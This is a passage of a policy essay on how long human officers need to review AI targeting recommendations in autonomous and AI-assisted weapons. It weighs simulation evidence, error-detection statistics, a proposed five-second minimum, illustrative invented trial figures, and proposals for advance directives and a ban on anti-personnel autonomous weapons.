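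The software may also change after the trial. In one of the Air Force's experiments, a single change to an algorithm would have made a tool much more accurate, and an improvement like that can change how people behave. Suppose a trial uses software that gets 300 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors and approve the other 60. An update then cuts the errors to 100. If reviewers still catch 80 per cent, they will approve 20 wrong recommendations. If they become less watchful and catch only 60 per cent, they will approve 40. The system is still safer than it was before the update, but twice as many mistakes get through as the trial results suggested.

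### What sixty clean trials prove

Even if a simulation matched combat perfectly, a crew that caught every planted error could still be unreliable. If a crew misses each error with probability p, its chance of catching n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 60 trials without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as one in 20, because a crew with that rate has nearly a 5 per cent chance of catching 60 errors in a row.

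In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication. They credit it to the statistician James Hanley and advise using it only when n exceeds 30.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. Sixty trials with six officers may not meet that condition. In the extreme case, each officer either always notices a certain kind of error or never does, so ten trials with one officer are no more informative than one trial. The experimenters then have only six independent observations, and as many as 39 per cent of all officers could be unable to notice the error.

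Low failure rates take a long time to demonstrate. To show that officers miss fewer than one error in 1,000, experimenters would have to plant about 3,000 errors, and the officers would have to catch them all. Reviewing these at a minute each would take 50 hours. If errors made up a realistic 5 per cent of recommendations, officers would have to review 60,000 recommendations, which would take 1,000 hours.

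The 3/n figure is an upper limit, not a best estimate, so a clean record does not mean that a crew probably misses 5 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. An analyst who adds the 5 per cent limits for three safeguards gets 15 per cent, but it is very unlikely that all three have failure rates that high.

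### People miss rare errors more often

To save time, experimenters usually make the machine's errors much more common in trials than they would be in real use. Psychologists have studied how the frequency of targets affects people who search images for them, such as weapons in suitcases. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. An officer checking a machine's output has a similar task, in which the target is a wrong recommendation.

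Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. This shift was large, and neither professional experience nor the time limit reliably affected it. People's ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change.

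Suppose half the recommendations in a trial are wrong, and a reviewer catches 84 per cent of the errors and rejects 16 per cent of the correct recommendations. In use, where only 50 in 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the same reviewer might demand more evidence before rejecting one. With the same ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, the reviewer could then catch 58 per cent of errors and reject 4 per cent of correct recommendations.

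| | Wrong recommendations approved | Correct recommendations rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer behaves as in the trial | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Reviewer demands more evidence | 21 | 38 | 59 |

The reviewer makes far fewer mistakes overall by demanding more evidence, so the change is not simply carelessness, but it also lets 13 more wrong attacks through.

The effect may be smaller in war than in these experiments. It was larger when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and targeting officers seldom learn that. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that journals had favoured large effects, and they could not get usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. But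 *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists, airport screeners and drivers have shown the effect.

Extra time may not solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together, but neither helped. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and this also increased false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a forced delay did reduce the shift.

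An armed force could plant errors in real target lists to keep officers alert. This might do no better than adding a second reviewer, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases had no advantage over double screening. Experimenters can at least measure the effect of frequency by planting the same errors at two rates, such as one in five and one in 100.

### How well simulators predict real performance

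The most direct comparisons come from medicine, where supervisors can score the same person in a simulator and at work. In *Simulation versus real-world performance*, Weersink, Hall and colleagues (2019) compared simulator and workplace scores for 17 Canadian doctors in specialist training resuscitating critically ill patients. The correlation was 0.63, so simulator scores accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in workplace scores. With so few doctors, the true correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.85. Two raters who scored the same simulated case agreed only moderately, and this inconsistency may have lowered the correlation.

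The doctors averaged 4.19 at work and 3.34 in the simulator. The simulator average may be too low, since the live raters' average scores for the four simulated cases imply about 3.7. The doctors also helped choose which real cases their supervisors scored, and may have picked the ones that went well. Still, the simulator does not seem to have been the easier test.

The link was much weaker among physiotherapists. *Simulation-based clinical assessment identifies threshold competence to practise physiotherapy in Australia* reports a correlation of 0.28, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation, although average scores were similar in both settings (12.0 with real patients and 11.5 in simulation). A simulator can give roughly the right average for a group and still predict individual performance poorly. Poor individual prediction matters more for certifying an officer than for setting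 a review time that applies to everyone.

Improvements people make in a simulator may also be smaller on the job. *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills* (Vermylen, Cohen and Cook, 2025) found that training people until they reached a set standard had a large effect on their skills, but only small effects on patient care and patient outcomes.

Police decisions to shoot are closer to targeting, but the evidence is thinner. *Complex Motor Learning and Police Training*, a review, found that nobody had validated simulators for decisions about the use of force. It also cites a study in which a virtual medical emergency put less strain on the heart than a live exercise. *A Reasonable Officer* (Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues, 2022) put 122 serving police officers through a realistic scenario involving lethal force. Their heart rates reached about 150 beats a minute, and they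 experienced distortions such as tunnel vision, much as officers do when they use force on duty. The scenario reproduced the symptoms of stress, but this does not prove the officers would make the same decisions on the street.

Landman and colleagues compared how pilots handled expected and unexpected stalls in a simulator, so their results do not show how the same pilots would perform in a real aircraft.

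Military test results can change with the kind of test. A Pentagon official told Slate that the newer Patriot missile hit 10 of 11 targets in development tests, which check whether the technology works. In operational tests, which are meant to simulate combat, it hit fewer than half, mainly because of computer faults. These figures measure the weapon's performance, not the crew's. No published study appears to have compared how many of a machine's errors the same officers catch in a simulator and in combat.

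### Does failing count for more than passing?

Combat is harder than a simulation, so it seems a crew that fails in the simulator will certainly fail in combat, while a crew that passes might still fail. If so, trials can show that a review time is too short but never that it is long enough.

Suppose that half of all proposed review procedures would work in combat. If the simulation is easier than combat, perhaps 95 per cent of the procedures that would work pass it, along with 60 per cent of those that would not. A procedure that passes then has a 61 per cent chance of working in combat, only slightly above the 50 per cent chance it had before the trial, while one that fails has an 11 per cent chance.

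The evidence supports this argument in part. Berkun's trainees did worse on average under threat, and Landman's pilots did worse when surprised. But the argument assumes that the people in the trial are at least as capable and motivated as the people who will fight. Students who are bored or have never seen a targeting screen may fail where a trained crew would succeed. Such participants might pass with 60 per cent of the good procedures and 40 per cent of the bad ones. If a procedure was equally likely to be good or bad before the trial, the chance that it is good would then be 60 per cent after a pass and 40 per cent after a failure, so the two results would be equally weak evidence.

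Some evidence also supports this objection. Berkun's experienced soldiers did worse than trainees when nothing seemed to be at stake. Only 44 per cent of the physiotherapists passed in simulation, compared with 56 per cent with real patients. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivated people miss fewer rare targets.

The reason for a failure can help show whether it would also occur in combat. If a crew fails because the screen does not show whether an aircraft is climbing, a more motivated crew will still lack that information. If the fastest trained crews need 20 seconds to open and read the file, a 15-second window will also be too short in combat. But if cadets approve wrong recommendations because they have stopped paying attention, experimenters should repeat the trial with trained crews before rejecting the procedure.

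### Slowing the machine down

Simulations can also help people prepare for decisions that they will have no time to make in combat. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes slowing down fast systems in simulation so that people can work through each decision and then authorise actions in advance. For example, a ship's captain could watch in slow motion as the air-defence system selects targets, and change its limits if it selects a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

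The absence of fear matters less here because a captain would normally set such limits calmly before a battle. The main weakness is that the captain can review only the situations that someone thought to simulate.

The table compares what researchers can learn from each kind of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment with planted errors | Whether more time or a different screen changes how many errors these participants catch | How many errors trained crews would catch in combat |
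| Simulation with trained crews and realistic equipment | How long crews need, and which errors they miss at a given workload | How they would act in mortal danger or against an enemy with new tactics |
| Deception or harsh training that causes real fear | How fear changes performance on a specific task | Whether targeting decisions would change in the same way, unless the task includes them |
| Military exercise | How fast staff and software work together, and where the procedure breaks down | How many errors people catch, unless the organisers plant some |
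| Logs from real operations | How long officers spend on each recommendation and what information they open | Whether their decisions were right, unless someone later finds out |
| Investigation of a mistaken attack | How one failure happened, and what the people involved could have checked | How often such failures happen, and how often people prevent them |

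## Setting limits from trial results

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, called on Congress in *Hands on the Trigger* to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon carries out a lethal attack. The Pentagon's directive and the United Nations talks had left out such a number.

### A five-second minimum

Under this rule, human approval would be the default, and anyone who wanted a weapon to attack without it would have to justify the exception. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Time-critical defensive systems would be exempt because incoming weapons move too fast for a person to decide. The examples in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* are systems that protect tanks from incoming rockets within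 milliseconds and systems that shoot down artillery shells and mortar rounds.

The exemption may cover the case the group relies on most, in which the Patriot computer classified the British Tornado as an incoming missile. If defences against incoming missiles are exempt, the crew would have been exempt because of the classification they needed to check. The exemption would work better if it depended on facts that don't come from the machine, such as whether friendly aircraft or airliners are using the same airspace.

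The wording also leaves a loophole for target lists. The group wants at least five seconds to pass between the machine's recommendation and the attack, but a name can wait in a queue for an hour before an officer approves it in one second. The Israeli officer who reported spending 20 seconds on each name took four times the minimum. A rule for target lists would have to be based on how long the reviewer has the evidence open.

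The group illustrates the problem with an invented naval officer whose screen labels a boat hostile with 94 per cent confidence. She should ask whether the radio signal came from the boat in the picture and whether the software was trained on images of this type of hull, but she could not answer either question in five seconds.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, as it believes the Patriot shootdowns did, an operator cannot process and override a recommendation, so human control is only nominal. (The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide.) If the group is right about ten seconds, its own five-second minimum is too short. It replies that five seconds is a floor, that commanders can demand more, and that the delay makes a remedy possible but is not itself a remedy.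 That is a reasonable case for having some minimum, but not for choosing five seconds over twelve.

### Where the five seconds come from

The group says that people cannot build even minimal awareness of a situation in less than about three seconds, that they gain from extra time up to about seven, and that they gain less after that. Five is the middle of this range. The main source is an experiment on driving by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*

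Thirty-four young people at a Dutch engineering university watched animated clips of driving on a three-lane motorway. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked whether each was slower than, faster than or as fast as their own. They counted the cars about as well after 7 seconds as after 20. Their placement of the cars improved with clip length up to about 12 seconds, and their judgements of speed were still improving at 20.

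None of the clips lasted five seconds, and the experiment did not establish a three-second threshold. The closest evidence for one is a pilot study in which seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over the car. They generally considered 12 seconds sufficient, and three seconds was the minimum. The levelling-off at seven seconds applies to counting cars. Judging how things were moving took longest, and the Vincennes crew made their fatal mistake on that kind of judgment, about whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

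Lu and colleagues write that nobody can recommend one warning time for all situations, because the time drivers need depends on how complex the traffic is. They add that their results may underestimate this time, because the traffic was simple and the participants were alert and knew what they would have to do. The participants also had no decision to make, whereas a targeting officer must identify objects and decide whether to attack them.

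Other driving studies mostly suggest that drivers need more than five seconds. In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimated that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared warnings of four, six, eight and twelve seconds. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers in that study needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they were driving themselves. *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, reports on a simulator study in which drivers playing a game on a tablet looked at 29 per cent of hidden hazards after a four-second warning and 47 per cent after a six-second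 one.

One result supports the proposal. Lu and colleagues cite a simulator study in which few drivers handled a hazard safely with two seconds' warning, while those with five or eight seconds did considerably better. Five seconds' warning is therefore probably better than two, at least for steering around a visible hazard.

The group looks to Bryant and Smith's *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2011) for an upper limit. In the Canadian study, 24 volunteers guarded a checkpoint in a modified video game and had to shoot enemies while sparing friendly soldiers. They could open a map that showed where the friendly soldiers were. When the map was ten seconds out of date, participants shot more friendly soldiers, and telling them about the delay did not help.

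The ten seconds in Bryant and Smith's study were the age of the information, not the time participants took to decide. Bryant and Smith did not analyse response times, because they could not tell when a participant first noticed a figure. They also call their choice of ten seconds somewhat arbitrary. Americans for Responsible Innovation nevertheless takes the result as a sign that waiting longer than ten seconds can be harmful.

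The Canadian result matters for any compulsory delay. A soldier walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 15 metres in ten seconds, so a screen that freezes during the delay could make the final decision worse. The display has to keep updating, and the reviewer has to look at it again before approving. Neither source supports five seconds as enough time for a lethal decision.

### Deriving a limit from a trial

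A trial can supply a number with a clearer basis. Suppose researchers test trained crews with four review times and plant 200 errors at each. Before the trial, the armed force announces that it will adopt the shortest review time at which it can be confident that crews detect more than 75 per cent of errors, meaning that the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is above 75 per cent. All the results here are invented.

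If crews detect a share p of n independent errors, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly p − 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). At 15 seconds, crews detect 164 of the 200 errors, or 82 per cent, so the lower end is 0.82 − 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 200), or about 0.77.

| Review time | Errors detected | Error-detection rate | 95% confidence interval | Lower end above 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
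| 4 seconds | 110 of 200 | 55% | 48–62% | No |
| 8 seconds | 140 of 200 | 70% | 64–76% | No |
| 15 seconds | 164 of 200 | 82% | 77–87% | Yes |
| 30 seconds | 170 of 200 | 85% | 80–90% | Yes |

The armed force would set the minimum at 15 seconds. The trial does not prove that 8 seconds is too short, since the true rate at 8 seconds could be as high as 76 per cent, but the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the shorter time. The trial also does not show that 30 seconds is better than 15, because the difference is 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −4 to +10.

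The size of the trial affects which review times pass. With 100 errors at each review time instead of 200, the same 82 per cent would have a lower end of 74.5, and the 15-second review time would fail. An armed force that wants a short limit therefore has a good reason to pay for a large trial.

The errors also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange when each officer checks several. Suppose 20 officers check ten errors each, and two answers from the same officer have a correlation of 0.1. Statisticians divide the number of errors by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9, so the 200 errors count as only about 105 independent ones. The lower end then falls just below 75 per cent, and 15 seconds fails again. It would be better to use more officers and give each one fewer errors to check.

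Picking the shortest time that passes also raises the risk of relying on a lucky result, because several times were tested. If the true rate were exactly 75 per cent at all four times, each would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be nearly 10 per cent. The researchers should therefore repeat the 15-second condition with new crews before anyone writes it into a rule.

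A crew that rejected nine recommendations in ten at random would easily pass this test, so the rule also needs a maximum false-rejection rate. An average can also hide a serious weakness. If obvious and subtle errors were equally common, crews that caught 98 per cent of the obvious ones and 66 per cent of the subtle ones would score 82 per cent overall. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists who saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second detected 70 per cent of obvious cancers and 30 per cent of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98 per cent of the obvious cancers and 74 per cent of the subtle ones. Extra time helped more with the subtle cancers, so a review time based mainly on obvious errors will probably be too short for subtle ones.

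The 15 seconds cover only the checking. If opening the file and recording the decision take another 10 seconds, the limit for the whole task is 25 seconds. The armed force also has to allow for the difference between a simulator and combat. If it expected detection to fall by 10 percentage points under fire, neither 15 nor 30 seconds would meet the standard. Since doubling the time added only 3 points in the trial, a better display or a second reviewer would be more promising than allowing a full minute.

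### Choosing the 75 per cent

The limit would change with the threshold: at 60 per cent, 8 seconds would be enough, and at 85 per cent none of the four times would pass. The choice of threshold depends on how many wrong attacks people are willing to accept in return for speed, so no experiment can establish which one is right.

Trial results can show how much extra review time it takes to prevent each wrong attack. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. With 8 seconds for each recommendation, reviewers would let 15 wrong attacks through, and with 15 seconds they would let 9 through. The longer review prevents six wrong attacks and adds just under two hours of work, or about 19 minutes for each attack prevented. Going from 15 to 30 seconds prevents another 1.5 and adds more than four hours, or nearly three hours for each. If the targets are family homes, three hours of an officer's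 time is well worth spending to prevent a mistaken strike. A crew under missile attack may not have time even for the increase from 8 to 15 seconds.

The choice is also partly legal. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) discuss the report that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They argue that an armed force using such a system accepts the virtual certainty of attacking people it cannot lawfully attack, and so breaks the law of war. On that view, a known rate of undetected errors could be evidence against the armed force that measured it. Others would reply that unaided analysts also make mistakes, and that the law requires feasible precautions, not perfection. A force that refused to measure its error rate would make just as many mistakes and know less about them.

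The threshold could apply to wrong attacks instead of detected errors. If a machine is wrong 300 times in 1,000, reviewers who catch 75 per cent of its errors still let 75 wrong attacks through. If it is wrong ten times, they let through two or three. A cap on wrong attacks would reward better software, but a very accurate machine could meet it with almost no human checking. The cap would also require the armed force to know how often the machine is wrong in war, which is much harder to measure than how often people catch planted errors. Using both standards would limit the weaknesses of each.

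Elected officials, or ministers who answer to them, should choose the threshold before the trial starts. An agency that sees the results first could easily settle on whatever threshold its new system meets.

### Limits on workload, risk and software changes

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time scarcity. It is inherent when it comes from the situation, as when a nuclear missile will arrive in less than 30 minutes, and induced when it comes from superiors who want people to keep up with the machine. Their example of induced scarcity is Gaza, where sources told +972 Magazine that AI had raised production from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and one said "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Limits on workload suit these cases best because commanders can end a shortage of time that they caused.

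Faster software does not always give people more time. In nuclear early warning, AI could detect a launch sooner, but Amoroso and colleagues point out that people would need time to verify such a consequential alarm. If the AI saved three minutes and verification took four, decision makers would have one minute less to decide.

Capping the number of recommendations per reviewer closes a loophole in a minimum review time. An officer who opens ten files at once, each with a 15-second countdown, can approve them all after 15 seconds, having given each an average of 1.5 seconds of attention. At 25 seconds per file, including clerical work, one person can handle 144 files an hour without a pause. A cap of 100 an hour would leave 36 seconds for each. Researchers could find the right cap by running trials in which crews work a full shift and checking when detection starts to fall. A cap alone does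 not guarantee care, because an officer can rush through the quota and then rest.

Giving riskier targets longer reviews would make the best use of the time. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that commanders may want more than five seconds where there are many civilians, the type of target is ambiguous or the attack is hard to reverse. But this approach is dangerous if the machine or its database determines which targets count as risky. The US database listed the school in Minab as a military site, so a system that relied on this record could have given it a short review. It would be safer to give every building the longest review unless a recent image justified a shorter one.

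Letting reviewers ask for more time is no substitute for setting limits from trial results, because their confidence may be a poor guide, as it was for the Australian cadets. In the study by Lu and colleagues, drivers who said they had too little time were not significantly worse at reconstructing the traffic.

Software could also slow down automatically when reviewers fall behind. If it sends 200 recommendations an hour to someone who can check 144, that person has 56 waiting after one hour and 448 after eight. An automatic brake would hold back new recommendations until the queue shortened and discard any whose information had become too old. This suits a target list of buildings but not an air-defence battery, which has to respond before incoming missiles hit. An enemy who learned about the brake might also use decoys to trigger it. A trial could test for this by flooding the crew with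 false targets and then sending a real one.

All these limits depend on the software staying the same. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the Pentagon to certify AI systems before it awards a contract, with a document that lists gaps in the training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. To show why this would be useful, its report describes how Maven's image recognition, trained mainly on footage of the Middle East, did badly when US forces first used it in Ukraine. But a certificate issued before the contract describes only the software at that time, and tests of software alone cannot show how well people catch its errors.

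The armed force would therefore have to repeat the human trial after a major update or a move to a new region. Researchers would need about 280 independent errors before the change and 280 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall in detection from 82 to 72 per cent. Nobody could run a trial that large every week, so a force that wanted weekly updates would have to accept smaller checks for minor changes and save the full trial for changes that alter what the reviewer sees or how often the machine is wrong.

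### Faster enemies, idle waiting and late overrides

An enemy who accepts no such limits may act first. General John Murray, then head of the US Army Futures Command, said in 2021 that he was "not sure any human can keep up with a drone swarm" (Defense One, 2021). Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that its five-second rule would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that attack at machine speed, but notes that slow data links already delay American weapons.

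Murray's doubt is well founded if a person must approve each shot. One operator who spent five seconds on each of 60 drones would need five minutes, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 8 kilometres in that time. But Murray also acknowledged that a person might have to make the first decision. If the operator takes five seconds to authorise the defence against the whole swarm at once, the drones fly about 140 metres in that time. The operator has to judge whether this is a swarm and whether anything friendly is flying nearby, and can leave individual drones to the machine.

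The objection is weak for target lists, because a planner choosing among fixed buildings usually has hours or days, even if the enemy has faster software. Mobile launchers fall in between, because a crew may fire and drive away within minutes.

People may also wait out the delay without thinking. In the Belgian follow-up, time pressure did not increase reliance on obviously bad advice, so extra seconds may not change what people do with a recommendation. Amoroso and colleagues suggest two reasons why reviewers may defer to the machine even when they have time. People tend to judge by the information in front of them and neglect what is missing, and a list of targets is much easier to see than the reasons against attacking them. An officer who overrides the machine also risks personal blame if the override turns out badly, whereas one who approves can blame the machine.

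A countdown addresses neither problem. A rule could also require the reviewer to complete a specific check during the delay, such as opening a recent image and marking the feature that identifies the building as military. Officers may eventually click through this check out of habit as well. Experimenters can test whether it helps by comparing three groups: one that may answer after 5 seconds, one that must wait 15, and one that must wait 15 and complete the check. If only the third group catches more errors than the first, the rule should require the check, and the length of the delay matters less.

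Late overrides are also unreliable because a person on the loop who notices a mistake in the last second still has to act, and the weapon has to receive and execute the command. Lu and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which drivers with five seconds before a collision braked and steered more abruptly than drivers with seven. They also cite research suggesting that drivers may need 20 or even 40 seconds after taking over to fully stabilise the car. Someone who takes over a weapon in a hurry could likewise make a new mistake while correcting the old one.

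The decision window should therefore end at the last moment the system can be relied on to stop, which may be well before impact. Testers can find this moment by revealing a decisive fact at different times, such as a bus entering the target area 10, 5 or 2 seconds before the deadline, and counting how many attacks stop. A recommendation that goes unanswered should lapse if holding fire is safe. When holding fire could get the crew killed, as on the ship under missile attack, a decision they make earlier is more reliable.

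### Decisions rehearsed in advance

Devitt proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they later cannot decide for themselves. Commanders would rehearse with a system in development, exercises and simulation, then authorise it to act within stated limits. They would remain responsible for what it does. Devitt argues that training can speed up intuitive judgement, but nobody can deliberate properly in two seconds, so commanders must deliberate beforehand.

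Besides slowing down fast systems in simulation, experimenters would also speed up slow ones. For example, a supervisor could see in an afternoon the important choices an unmanned vessel makes while watching the sea for months. A swarm could run through many risky situations at full speed, and commanders would then study the range of outcomes.

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood likewise holds that human control need not be real-time. If he is right, a weapon can be under human control even when no human makes a decision in the final seconds, as the guided torpedo example suggests. A minimum review time would then be only one way to secure control, and a poor one for the fastest weapons.

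Two differences weaken the comparison with medicine. Patients who sign a directive accept the risk of a mistake about their own bodies, but a commander who signs one imposes that risk on other people without their consent. Doctors and relatives can also interpret a patient's wishes when something unexpected happens, while a weapon applies its instructions as written. Devitt acknowledges that the proposal does not set legal requirements, prohibitions or operational limits, so each directive would still need them.

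Trials can supply some of those limits. By the 3/n rule, a captain who sees no unacceptable actions in 100 independent simulated engagements must still allow for a rate of such actions of up to 3 per cent in similar situations. A directive should therefore state the conditions it assumes, such as no civilian air traffic within a certain distance, and lapse when they no longer hold or when it reaches a set expiry date. Researchers could test a draft directive in situations its writers did not foresee and count how often the system attacks when the writers would have wanted it to hold fire.

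The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2022) proposes similar limits for autonomous weapons that attack objects. It would restrict the types of target, how long and over what area a weapon operates, and the scale of its use, so that people can still exercise judgement about a specific attack. A commander has far fewer situations to anticipate with a weapon that may attack only radars, inside a ten-kilometre square, for 20 minutes, than with one that may roam for a week.

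### Banning weapons that target people

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, rather than limit the time or area of their use. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, again argued for a specific ban. Two weeks earlier, the ICRC (2026) had regretted that the treaty's member states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

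The case for a ban is partly practical. Whether a person is a lawful target can depend on what they are doing at that moment, and a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded becomes protected at once. A machine may fail to recognise this, and trials could measure how often. But supporters of a ban also argue that leaving the decision to a machine violates the dignity of the person killed and spreads responsibility so thinly that nobody truly bears it. A low error rate would not answer that objection, so someone who holds this view can accept every result in the invented trial and still reject the weapon.

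Critics of the dignity argument ask why it should matter to the victim whether a person or a machine chose the moment of death, especially if the machine makes fewer mistakes. Better trials will not settle this disagreement, because it is about values. Even people who care only about consequences might see one advantage in a ban, since an inspector can more easily establish that a weapon is designed to attack people than that its operator had enough time to think.

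The ICRC (2026) also compares two earlier weapons bans. States restricted anti-personnel landmines before prohibiting them, but they banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely, which prevented the injuries those lasers would have caused. The laser ban is an encouraging but imperfect precedent for autonomous weapons, because few armies depended on blinding lasers, while many now see autonomy as a way to keep fighting when an enemy jams their radio links.

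A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would leave much of the problem of fast decisions unsolved. Article 36, the group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", supports such a ban but stresses in *Targeting people* (2019) that it would not be enough. The ban would not apply to software that gives an officer a list of names and waits for approval, so the 20-second checks in Gaza could continue. It also would not clearly cover systems that attack aircraft or vehicles, even though these may have people inside, as the Tornado did.
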